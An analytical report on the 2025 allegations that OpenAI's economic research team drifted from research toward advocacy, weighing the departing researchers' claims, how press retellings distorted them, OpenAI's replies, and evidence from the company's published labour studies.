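# Allegations in 2025 that OpenAI's economic research drifted toward advocacy

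## What did the departing researchers allege, and how is it known?

On 9 December 2025, Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left the company, partly because it had grown reluctant to publish findings unfavorable to AI. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had widened the team's work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has an economic research team that studies how people use AI and how AI affects work and the economy. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* calls it "a small team within an AI lab". Its members are employees, and the company can approve, delay or withhold what they write. Wired's sources described a slide from research into advocacy, meaning work chosen or framed to advance an organization's interests rather than to answer a question regardless of the result. They also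 described selective publication, meaning the release of some findings and not others depending on their content. The two can occur separately, since a team could publish everything it finds and still study only convenient questions.

### The team and its place in the company

OpenAI studied economics well before it had a chief economist. In an early research agenda, Sam Manning of the research organization OpenResearch, Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI and colleagues proposed using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to study effects on productivity, employment, skill development, competition between firms, consumer prices and economic inequality. OpenAI invited outside researchers to take part, reasoning that its own choices in designing and releasing models could influence the economic effects.

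The economists of that period belonged to OpenAI's policy research group. An undated OpenAI job ad, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a potential source of economic disruption". AGI is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The person hired would forecast AI's effects and evaluate policies to soften the harmful ones.

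By 2024 the economists formed a sub-team under Mishkin, who left OpenAI in May 2026. They were part of AGI Readiness, a group led by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research, that advised executives on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. On 22 October 2024 OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji as its first chief economist (OpenAI, 2024). Chatterji, a professor at Duke University, had coordinated the Biden White House's semiconductor program and had been chief economist of the US Commerce Department. The next day Brundage announced his resignation. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the economists would move under Chatterji and the rest of AGI Readiness would be distributed among other teams. He told staff the same in a message that Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduced in full.

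OpenAI gave Chatterji a broad remit covering growth and job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure, long-run labor market trends, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. The company hoped the research would help others "maximize the benefits of AI as an economic driver" and prepare for the challenges. This puts benefits ahead of disruption, reversing the order in the older job ad, but the difference is weak evidence because a press announcement and a recruiting ad have different readers. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* (2025), a job ad from July 2025, is more telling. In it, two months before the departure that Wired reported, OpenAI called the team its "central hub for understanding and communicating" the economics of AI, and asked for both help producing "thought leadership" and research on employment and wages. Communication was therefore openly part of the job,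 and the later complaint was about how much room it left for research.

According to Wired, as cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase, and has a reputation as an expert in damage control. DigiconAsia's *Economist’s real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that Lehane directs OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. OpenAI's own documents are consistent with this reporting line. It announced Chatterji's appointment under a "Global Affairs" heading, and the July 2025 ad listed Global Affairs as the team's department.

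Both men have stayed, but it is unclear whether the line still holds. *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026) described Chatterji in August 2026 as chief economist, with a team studying AI's effect on jobs. In November, Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, still described Lehane as leading global affairs. Lehane had also run communications since January, a temporary arrangement that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, expected to end when Hazelbaker started in early December.

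The job ads, however, have changed. OpenAI's ad for an *Economist* on the same team, online in July 2026, listed the post under "Finance". The company was still using the old label for another vacancy, *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, and for the web page of *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, its April 2026 jobs study. The new listing suggests that the economists moved to the finance department, but none of these documents names Chatterji's current superior, and a company can refile a vacancy for budget reasons alone. A move to finance would not remove the team from commercial pressure either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said the company should be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027.

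### What Wired reported, and on what evidence

Wired's central claim is that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing its economists' negative findings. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the fullest retelling, attributes the claim to anonymous experts and insiders. They suggested that OpenAI had grown cautious about work on economic downsides such as displacement (workers losing jobs, hours or pay because AI does the work) and preferred to promote good news, such as a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. In DigiconAsia's version, OpenAI scaled back studies of the kind it published in 2023 on which sectors were vulnerable to AI.

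Those two versions would require different evidence. If OpenAI withheld finished work, there should be drafts, review comments and someone who blocked publication. If it commissioned fewer studies of vulnerable jobs, there might be only a shift in its research agenda and no suppressed paper. None of the four outlets names a withheld paper, dates a refusal or identifies who refused, so nobody outside the company can check the claim directly. It could still be true, since insiders who wished to stay anonymous had reason to leave out details that could identify them.

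*OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, by Landymore for the technology site Futurism, cites four Wired sources for the claim that at least two members of the team quit over the issue. One was Tom Cunningham, whose departure in September 2025 is a matter of public record. No outlet named the other, and the reports differ in how firmly they state that person's motive. Landymore attributes both exits to frustration over publishing. eWeek's opening sentence does too, but the article later reports only that another member of the team had left in recent months, "suggesting deeper unease". DigiconAsia says only that Cunningham's exit "aligns with" another. The safest reading is that several insiders linked the second departure to the dispute, and that the person who left has given no public account of it.

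Cunningham made his own allegation in a farewell message to colleagues. eWeek reported that he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. It attributes this account to "sources cited by WIRED", but describes a Slack message that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in response, after Cunningham had gone, as "seen by WIRED". The reporter therefore read Kwon's words but knew Cunningham's through people who described or quoted them. DigiconAsia refers to "internal documents" in the plural, but Kwon's message is the only one that any of the retellings says Wired saw.

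Cunningham's farewell message is reasonably good evidence of what he thought when he left, because he wrote it for colleagues who knew the work and could have contradicted him. It does not establish that his complaint was fair, and even the exact terms of the complaint are uncertain. A "tension" between two roles may mean that advocacy had already taken over, or that the team was still doing both jobs uncomfortably. Too little of the message has been made public to tell which he meant.

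Wired also spoke to an economist who had previously worked with OpenAI and asked not to be named. According to Landymore, the economist alleged that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. Anyone can read the published research, so this claim depends much less on trusting an anonymous source. Landymore does not say whether the economist had also seen work that OpenAI held back.

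### What Cunningham has said under his own name

Cunningham was well placed to notice a change because he began working on the economics of AI in mid-2024, some months before Chatterji arrived. According to the CV on his website, he holds a doctorate in economics from the London School of Economics and worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI's data science staff in 2023.

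Cunningham also worked on research that critics have presented as promotional. His CV lists him as an author of a September 2025 report on how people use ChatGPT, which Chatterji led. Landymore calls the report "suspiciously glowing" and then turns immediately to the unnamed economist's complaint. Cunningham's authorship does not undercut his own complaint, since an author can have misgivings about his workplace and still stand by a paper. But it does make it risky to treat the paper as an example of what he was complaining about.

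Cunningham has said very little in public about leaving OpenAI. In notes from October 2025, two months before the Wired article, he wrote that he would explain his exit "another time". He gave a separate reason for joining METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. His biography on METR's website, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions his time on the economic research team and the ChatGPT paper, but neither it nor his CV gives a reason for his leaving. He has not repeated, expanded or withdrawn the charge in any of these places. The accusation attributed to him in the press therefore consists of a few words from a private message, which he did not publish himself.

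### How the claim hardened

Cunningham's words grew harsher as other outlets repeated them. In eWeek's text, Cunningham describes a tension between two roles. Gizmodo wrote that the team "was pretty much functioning as" the company's advocacy arm, which leaves out the other role. Landymore went further, writing that the team was "veering away from doing real research" and acting like its employer's "propaganda arm". These are Landymore's own words, printed without quotation marks, but a reader could easily take them for a close paraphrase of Cunningham. Soon afterwards, the podcast host Whitaker credited Futurism and told listeners that Cunningham had warned of "basically, a propaganda arm".

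The headlines went further than the articles. Futurism's has Cunningham "Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth", and eWeek's has him "Accusing Company of Silencing Research", but neither article quotes him saying anything of the kind. The idea of suppression comes from Wired's anonymous sources, and the headlines attributed it to Cunningham, the only person named.

On 12 December 2025, DigiconAsia paraphrased Cunningham's complaint as a conflict between rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity" for OpenAI's tools. It used no quotation marks, and the phrase reads like a reworking of "de facto advocacy arm". In February 2026, in an article on senior staff leaving OpenAI, TechBriefly printed almost the same sentence inside quotation marks, as Cunningham's words from the farewell message. eWeek quotes a quite different phrase from Wired's reporting. Nothing supports TechBriefly's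 version as a quotation, and writers who want Cunningham's words would do better to quote "de facto advocacy arm" and attribute it to Wired's sources.

DigiconAsia also reported, citing Wired's sources, that OpenAI had been reluctant to release studies like "GPTs are GPTs", a paper on which kinds of work AI could affect. "GPTs are GPTs" came out in 2023, though this wording could suggest that OpenAI had tried to hold it back. The article's earlier wording, that OpenAI had scaled back similar studies since then, makes better sense.

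### Brundage's earlier complaint

Wired discussed Cunningham's exit alongside that of Brundage, who had left eleven months earlier. eWeek, citing Wired, quotes Brundage as saying that publishing on every important topic had become "hard for me". Brundage published the reasons for leaving in full, so there is no need to rely on either outlet's account of them.

Brundage's post lists three reasons for leaving, which he found hard to rank. His complaint about publishing is part of the first, which concerns what he gave up by staying. He lacked time for some important topics and thought that work on others would have more effect from outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, with its output "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's stance on reviewing publications, but he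 thought it reasonable for companies to place some constraints on what their researchers publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. He wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much", but did not specify which constraints he meant.

Several outlets left out Brundage's acceptance of some limits. Gizmodo, for example, quoted the words "become too much" without it. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) reported Brundage as saying that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say in published research. That is a fair guess at the reason for his complaint, but Brundage had written only that the limits had become too much for him. DigiconAsia described his difficulty in publishing as difficulty in "speaking freely" and presented the breakup of AGI Readiness as a result, a connection that Brundage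 did not make.

Brundage may also have softened his criticism in the post. Meyer noted that Brundage thanked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments on a draft, and that the company had offered to support his next project with money, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. Obsolete suggested that he might also have held back to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining the company. That is speculation, as is Meyer's suggestion that losing the economists to Chatterji may have been a "final straw".

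Brundage's complaint, as written, does not accuse OpenAI of letting favorable findings through and stopping unfavorable ones. A review process that was slow and cautious about every topic would produce the same frustration. The post does mention bias as the second reason for leaving, but there Brundage was writing about himself. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working inside it, and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He said he had tried to be impartial but was "sure there has been some bias".

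Brundage wrote the post in the week that OpenAI announced Chatterji's appointment, before the economists had done any significant work under the new chief. It is first-hand evidence that a senior researcher already found OpenAI's publication review too heavy in 2024. Because of its timing, it has limited bearing on Cunningham's case and cannot show that the economic research team later changed course.

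## How did OpenAI reply, and does the reply answer the charge?

Two OpenAI replies from 2025 are at least partly public. Soon after Cunningham left in September, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent staff a Slack message defending the company's approach to difficult findings. For the December article, a spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, gave Wired a statement describing the economic research team's work. In the passages that other outlets quote, neither man said whether OpenAI had held back a finished study.

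### Kwon's argument

Kwon told staff that his view of "hard subjects" was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". In the message, quoted by eWeek, he said that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and the leading one. Because OpenAI puts into the world what its researchers study, he argued, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* and Landymore both add that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions".

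This is a reasonable position for an AI company. A university economist who finds that chatbots are putting translators out of work can do little beyond publishing the result. OpenAI can change the product, pay for retraining or press governments to act. If it published the finding and did nothing else, people could fairly ask why it had left the problem to others. But the same responsibility strengthens the case for publishing, because a company whose product may be putting people out of work has more reason to warn them than a bystander does.

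Kwon's argument could lead to two rules. OpenAI might publish unwelcome findings as they come and add proposals for dealing with them, or it might withhold the findings until it has a solution to offer. To see how much the rules differ, suppose that in March the team finishes a study of companies that adopted ChatGPT and finds that they cut their translation staff by a tenth within a year.

If solutions are an addition to the research, the paper comes out in March, after the usual checks. It might include a section on retraining, or OpenAI might publish its proposals separately in June. Either way, translators, employers and governments learn of the losses in March. Even this rule would put some pressure on the research, because only unwelcome findings would need the extra work, and a small team might start to prefer topics that avoid it. The company might also favor remedies that suit it.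 But readers would have the findings and could judge the remedies themselves.

If OpenAI publishes research on a problem only once it has a solution, the research could be delayed indefinitely. OpenAI cannot set up large retraining programs without governments, for example. Someone at the company would also have to decide when a proposal was good enough, and could always ask for a better one. But a study showing that ChatGPT saves translators an hour a day would need no solution and could be published at once. Unfavorable findings would therefore be published later than favorable ones, or never, even if nobody ever rejected a paper because of its conclusion. That would be selective publication, though the executives in charge could sincerely deny suppressing anything.

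Researchers in some fields do wait for a remedy before publishing. People who find a software security flaw often tell the maker privately and delay publication until a fix is ready, because attackers could use the details. The case for delay is much weaker with job losses. Publication might encourage a few more employers to make the same cuts, but silence would leave translators less time to retrain or bargain.

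Kwon's quoted words fit the first rule better. He said that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, and he is not quoted as making a solution a precondition. Windows Central and Landymore also understood him to want solutions as well as research. Their reading is only modest support, because both were retelling Wired's article, and the phrases "not only" and "not just" that link solutions to research are their own. They quote only "build solutions" from Kwon's sentence on the subject.

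The quotations are also compatible with the second rule. A commitment to talk about a subject is weaker than a commitment to publish findings on it, and Kwon, as quoted, does not mention timing or who decides. Windows Central wrote that Kwon "dismissed" the researchers' claims, which is too strong. He explained why OpenAI should not behave purely as a research institution, and someone who thought the economists were under pressure to do advocacy could fully accept that explanation.

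It is also unclear whether Kwon was setting a rule, since he introduced the remark as "my POV" (point of view). According to a biography that OpenAI posted for an October 2025 event, Kwon oversaw the policy, legal and social impact research teams. But Wired reported that Chatterji worked under Lehane, so Kwon may have had no direct say over the economists' papers. Still, staff may well treat the opinion of such a senior executive as guidance.

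OpenAI's later publications fit the more generous reading better. In 2026 it released a set of policy proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Adrian Ecoffet, the research scientist who led the work, told The Deep View for its article *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* that about three dozen researchers had written the proposals with the policy team. One of the two main themes was how to spread the economic gains from AI. OpenAI can evidently develop solutions without tying them to the release of a particular finding.

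OpenAI has also published research on subjects close to the translator example. Its April 2026 jobs study covered automation risk and included a section on policy, and *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with the freelance marketplace Upwork, covered shifting demand for freelance work. These show that OpenAI was willing to publish on the subject in 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2025, because OpenAI published them after the Wired article and may have changed its practice in response.

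### Friedlander's statement

Friedlander told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He called the team's analysis rigorous and said it helped OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how people use AI and how AI is shaping the economy, including "where benefits are emerging and where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". If this is accurate, it fairly answers the claim that the team studies only good news. It also counts against the version of the allegation in which OpenAI simply lost interest in vulnerable jobs.

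Some independent detail supports the claim of a wider scope. In a 2026 interview (iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*), Chatterji said he had organized the team into three groups. One studies jobs and the future of work, another how businesses adopt AI, and a third the "AGI economy", meaning questions the usual tools of economics do not cover. He also recalled asking for a job description when OpenAI approached him and being told, in effect, to write his own. OpenAI's 2026 ad for an economist listed labor markets, the behavior of firms, market dynamics and the wider economy as research areas. The company also set up a program for outside economists that year.

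How much the scope has widened depends on the starting point. Chatterji's team may have had more people and data, but Manning, Mishkin and colleagues had already proposed several of the same subjects in their early research agenda.

The larger problem is that the charge concerned what OpenAI does with unfavorable results, and growth is little evidence of that. For example, a company might publish all four studies its team finishes in a year, two favorable to AI and two unfavorable. The next year, an expanded team might finish twelve, six of each kind, and the company might publish all six favorable studies but only three of the others. Published output would more than double, and the public would see three unfavorable studies instead of two. Friedlander's description would fit this team even though the company had withheld half of that year's unfavorable findings.

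He also said the analysis helps OpenAI as well as policymakers and the public, without separating internal from public uses. In its July 2025 job ad, OpenAI likewise gave the team the task of shaping both "internal strategy and the global conversation". A study that executives read but never released would still help OpenAI. His mention of the public implies that the team publishes some of its work, which nobody disputes, but not that it publishes its work regardless of the results.

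eWeek introduced the statement by writing that OpenAI had "publicly denied suppressing research". None of the words it then quotes or paraphrases from Friedlander is such a denial. He may have made one in a part of the statement that eWeek left out, or eWeek may have treated the claim of expansion as a denial. The distinction matters because a plain denial would commit the company to something that a former employee with a withheld draft could disprove. A claim that the team has grown carries no such risk. It is safest to attribute the denial to eWeek's account and to quote Friedlander only on the team's scope.

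### What the economists have said themselves

Neither Chatterji nor any other current member of the team appears to have answered the Wired article directly in public. The team's fullest account of how it works is *The “How” and “Why”*, an undated Substack post that OpenAI's economists signed collectively. It refers to a research series that began in July 2026, so they wrote it at least seven months after the article.

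The economists believe AI is transformational and already does some valuable work as well as trained professionals. Because each new model changes what people can do with AI, they put measurement first. They list three broad subjects: the labor market, including layoffs; how organizations adopt AI; and the economic effects of changes in the technology itself, including the distribution of economic power. They promise to "measure and inform, but not overclaim", and say a small team cannot be the only source of truth. They also want to work with universities and with bodies such as the US Department of Labor and the World Bank, partly to learn what information is most useful to others.

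This is a respectable research program that plainly covers layoffs, but the post is a thin account of how the team sets priorities. The economists offer it as an answer to people who ask how they choose their work, yet they mostly list beliefs and subjects. They do not say why one study goes ahead of another, what happens when a result is bad for OpenAI, or who approves a paper for release.

It is unclear whether the post gives the economists' views or the company's. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, opened the blog of another OpenAI group, the Strategic Futures team, with a notice that its posts would give only their authors' views and not OpenAI's positions. The economists' post has no such notice. A disclaimer would tell readers whose opinion they were reading, though it would not prove that the writers were free to publish anything they liked.

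The wording of the post also resembles Friedlander's. The team wants to understand "where AI is creating opportunity, where it may create disruption". Friedlander had spoken of benefits that "are emerging" and disruptions that "may arise". Both the team and Friedlander describe the benefits as already happening and the harms as only possible. A critic could call that spin, but it may reflect what the economists think the evidence shows.

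Chatterji defended a similar caution in the iCapital interview. He said he worried most about the prospects of people starting their careers. He praised *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford University study of whether AI is hurting them, as careful work, but said it could not rule out every other explanation. He thought it wrong either to dismiss the evidence out of hand or to rely on it too heavily before there was more research. An economist with no stake in AI could say the same. The interview shows that Chatterji can discuss unwelcome evidence in public, as Kwon said OpenAI should. But OpenAI had no power to hold back the Stanford study, so the interview does not show what would happen if his own team produced such evidence.

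According to Lichtenberg (2026), OpenAI's chief economist was also among more than 200 economists, including Anthropic's chief economist, who signed "We Must Act Now", a short public warning released in July 2026. One of its organizers, Anton Korinek, compared the profession's position to "driving in the fog". His signature suggests that the OpenAI economist's job is not only to reassure people. But the statement was about how little economists can foresee, and signing it did not require OpenAI to release any of its own results.

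Chatterji came closest to the subject of the dispute later that month, when he defended his team's habit of publishing quickly. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports the argument from Chatterji's Substack that when results come out fast, people in government and business can use them "while the window for making decisions is still open".

Chatterji's argument is a strong reason to publish the translator study in March. If OpenAI waits until it has a remedy ready, a government may learn of the losses too late to respond. Applied to good and bad findings alike, his principle would rule out holding unwelcome ones until there is a solution, but the quoted passage does not say that he applies it that way. A team can publish its favorable studies within weeks and still withhold others. Chatterji also wrote the passage about ten months after Cunningham left, so it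 cannot show how the team worked in 2025.

Tiku's article includes a more direct promise from Jack Clark, who heads the internal think tank at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Clark said in May 2026 that the company's research helps produce better data for the world, and Tiku reports that he meant this to hold even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Such a promise is easy to make and hard for outsiders to check, but it addresses the treatment of bad news, which the quoted remarks by Kwon, Friedlander and Chatterji do not.

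Mishkin, who formerly led the economists, also spoke to Tiku after leaving OpenAI. Tiku reports that while there, Mishkin had pushed to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT. That suggests releasing the data took some persuasion, but not that anyone objected to what it showed. In the article, Mishkin criticizes the limits of such data and the industry's narrow picture of how AI affects work. The article does not quote her supporting or disputing the claim that OpenAI held back unfavorable findings.

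The main gap in OpenAI's public answer is therefore still how it approves papers. The company had written rules on publication, which Brundage helped draft. Neither the team's post nor the quoted part of Chatterji's defense describes those rules or says whether the economists' managers can stop a paper because of its conclusions.

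## Does OpenAI's published research show a drift?

Readers can check the charge of drift against OpenAI's published studies, six of which matter most, without relying on anonymous sources. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated which kinds of work could be sped up by large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It appeared more than a year before Chatterji arrived. Two papers came out in September 2025, the month Cunningham left. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations by purpose, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) appeared on 8 December, the day before Wired's article. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published in April, sorted US occupations by the pressure they face. *The Shift to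 Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published in June, studied Codex, by then a tool that carries out whole tasks for its user.

| Study | Question | Data | Main number | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, March 2023 | Which tasks could language models speed up? | 19,265 US job tasks, rated by people and GPT-4 | 19% of workers have at least half their tasks exposed | No estimate |
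| Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025 | What do people use ChatGPT for? | 1.5 million conversations | Over 70% of use is unrelated to work | No estimate |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, September 2025 | How close do models come to experts? | Tasks from 44 occupations | Models match or beat professionals nearly half the time | No estimate |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | How do businesses use AI, and what do they gain? | Usage data and a survey of 9,000 workers | 40 to 60 minutes saved per day of use | Not discussed |
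| Richmond, April 2026 | Which jobs will feel pressure first? | 921 occupations, plus ChatGPT usage data | 18% of jobs at relatively higher near-term risk | Main subject, but no forecast |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | How do people use AI agents at work? | Codex usage data | Weekly users up more than fivefold in five months | Brief remarks on hiring |

### What the 2023 ratings measured

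According to DigiconAsia, OpenAI cut back on studies like "GPTs are GPTs" after 2023, so that paper is the natural baseline for judging any drift. "GPTs are GPTs" was more neutral about jobs than DigiconAsia's account suggests.

Eloundou and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, a US database of the work done in each occupation. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. If ChatGPT alone could do that, the task was directly exposed. If it would take extra software built on the model, the task counted as half exposed in the paper's main measure. All other tasks counted as unexposed.

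The raters were GPT-4, the authors, and contractors who already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. Few of them had firsthand knowledge of the occupations, a weakness the authors acknowledged. On the main measure, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed about two-thirds of the time. The authors estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

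Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which is different from the chance of losing the job. Suppose ten bookkeepers at a firm each spend half the day on tasks that AI lets them finish in half the time. Each saves a quarter of the day, so seven or eight could do the work of ten. The firm might cut two jobs, or it might lower its prices, attract a third more business and still need all ten. The exposure rating is the same either way. Eloundou and colleagues said their measure did not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, and they did not predict how fast employers would adopt it.

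OpenAI's best-known study of vulnerable work did not forecast job losses, so a later study is not a retreat just because it doesn't forecast them either.

### The two papers of September 2025

Landymore found the ChatGPT usage paper "suspiciously glowing", but some of its results would do little to help sell ChatGPT to employers. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and that programming was a small part of use. They did conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value by helping people make decisions, but they based this on their interpretation of the messages and did not measure the value.

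OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, was much more promotional. It put "economic value" in its subheading and said the growth in use supported a belief that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right". That belief is a political position that can't be established by counting conversations.

GDPval is harder to classify as good or bad news. Patwardhan and colleagues built the test from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. This finding advertises OpenAI's models, but it is also unsettling for anyone who does such work for a living. The paper shares no author with the ChatGPT usage study, so it may be weak evidence of the economists' own priorities.

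### The 40 to 60 minutes

The December 2025 enterprise report gives critics their strongest example. LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025) credits it to the economics research team, and Chatterji signed the foreword. OpenAI combined usage data from its business customers with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. Three-quarters of the workers said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, said AI saved them an average of 40 to 60 minutes per active day.

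OpenAI did not explain how it chose the enterprises or the workers, or how many people declined to answer. The time savings come from people whose employers were already paying for the product, so companies that had tried it and given up would be missing. "Per active day" appears to mean a day on which the person used ChatGPT, which may not be every working day. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025), left out this qualification.

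Even a well-drawn survey would have trouble with this question, because someone who writes a memo with ChatGPT in twenty minutes has to guess how long it would have taken without it. They may leave out the time spent checking the text, and will almost certainly leave out the time a colleague later spends correcting it.

Time saved also does not automatically become extra output, as Chatterji and his coauthors noted in the June 2026 agents paper. Johnston and colleagues cited a field experiment in which workers with an AI tool saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they then did more work or different work. They cited another study in which large gains on single tasks led to smaller gains in finished output because later steps still depended on people. OpenAI gave no such caveats in its report, where it wrote that productivity benefits were "already materializing"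 across core business functions.

The report also treated a correlation as causation. Workers who used ChatGPT for more kinds of tasks reported saving more time, and OpenAI concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". But people whose work suits AI would both use it more and save more time with it.

If the survey figure is right, the time saved is 40 to 60 minutes, or 8 to 12% of an eight-hour day. In a firm with 100 such workers, that equals the working time of roughly 8 to 12 people. The firm could use that time to produce more or to employ fewer people, but OpenAI's report does not discuss the second possibility.

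One of OpenAI's case studies describes how Intercom, a software company, used OpenAI's technology to build a telephone agent that resolves 53% of calls without a person. OpenAI said that Intercom's AI agent was saving customers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that a conversation handled by a human typically costs $5 to $20 or more. It did not mention what happened to the people who used to take those calls.

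The report's framing is advocacy. It is also written for business customers and includes advice on how to adopt the product. Companies often publish such reports, but it is awkward that the chief economist put his name to this one.

### What the 18% means

Four months later OpenAI published a study that was mainly about jobs at risk. Richmond began with the 2023 exposure ratings and added two factors. The first was whether the job needs a person because the law requires one, the service depends on a human relationship, or the work is physical. The second was how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper, which determines whether the ten bookkeepers in the earlier example all keep their jobs.

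These steps produced four groups:

- **Higher automation risk (18% of jobs):** AI could do much of the work, nothing strictly requires a person, and demand probably would not grow enough to make up for it.
- **Reorganization (24%):** AI could do much of the work and people would still be needed, but perhaps fewer of them.
- **Growth (12%):** lower costs could raise demand enough to support more jobs.
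- **Less immediate change (46%):** no strong pressure in the near term.

The 18% comes to about 27 million jobs in occupations that look more vulnerable than others in the short run. Richmond gave no probability that any of these jobs will disappear, and wrote that the categories "are not job-loss forecasts".

Employment could also fall in the reorganization group, so 42% of jobs, rather than 18%, are in groups where the study found a risk of decline. Press coverage tended to miss this. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) was the first report on the study, and Kollmeyer, in an article carried by Morningstar, wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk of "being eliminated". That wording overstates the risk to those jobs and makes the rest sound safer than the study suggests.

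The method's central weakness is that it relies on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models to judge which occupations need a person and to estimate how demand would respond to a 10% fall in price. Richmond disclosed this and called the demand figures rough approximations, but those figures can move a job from the risk group to the growth group.

Richmond also compared ChatGPT usage across the groups, using data from the second half of 2025, and took the result as support for the framework. On Richmond's index, people were using ChatGPT for 23.8% of task time in the high-risk group and 22.7% in the growth group. Usage therefore barely differed between the jobs that AI might eliminate and those it might multiply.

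The study's evidence on actual job losses could also easily miss AI's effect if AI were mainly reducing the hiring of beginners. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three more exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group facing less change. OpenAI summarized this as showing no "simple displacement pattern", which is fair for the groups as a whole. But Richmond classified unemployed people by their most recent occupation. A graduate who has never been hired does not have one, and a graduate who waits tables after failing to find office work counts as employed in a restaurant.

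Despite the study's weaknesses, Richmond did not play down displacement. Richmond wrote that concerns about it "remain important" and recommended early warning systems and retraining for the most vulnerable occupations. OpenAI later extended the framework to Europe in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, again warning that the categories were not forecasts.

### Agents and "role expansion"

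In the June 2026 agents paper, Johnston and colleagues again studied usage. They estimated that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours had risen from 2.1% to 25.6% since December. They did not estimate the effect on employment, although they noted near the end that such changes "could affect team composition, hiring needs, career ladders". Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that the paper does not directly prove productivity gains, since a large volume of AI output is not the same as finished work.

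In the paper's acknowledgments, Johnston and colleagues thank Rob Friedlander, the spokesperson who answered Wired, for editorial feedback. They name four people who reviewed the paper, including Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI hired as chief financial officer in 2024. They also disclose that two university coauthors worked on it as paid contractors. They deserve credit for publishing these details, which show that communications and finance were both close to the research but not that anyone changed a finding.

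OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (July 2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from US users. It reported that 43.5% of messages about occupation-specific work involved tasks from an occupation other than the user's. The share drops to 16.8% when general work such as scheduling and summarizing is included.

The company described this as workers expanding their roles. One of its examples was a salesperson who explores data that "might once have gone to an analyst". The same change could mean less work for the analyst. The post doesn't discuss that possibility, though the data would fit it equally well.

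OpenAI's Global Affairs newsletter used the research in a similar way. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reported that people in jobs at higher risk of automation were no more worried about losing their jobs than most other workers. Workers can be wrong about their prospects, so this finding is not evidence that the jobs are safe.

### What independent researchers found

A favorable finding may be correct, so its direction alone does not show bias. Comparing it with research from outside the company is a better test, and outside researchers largely agree with OpenAI's broad findings.

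In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. Their main measure of exposure to AI came from OpenAI's 2023 paper "GPTs are GPTs". They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI through June 2026.

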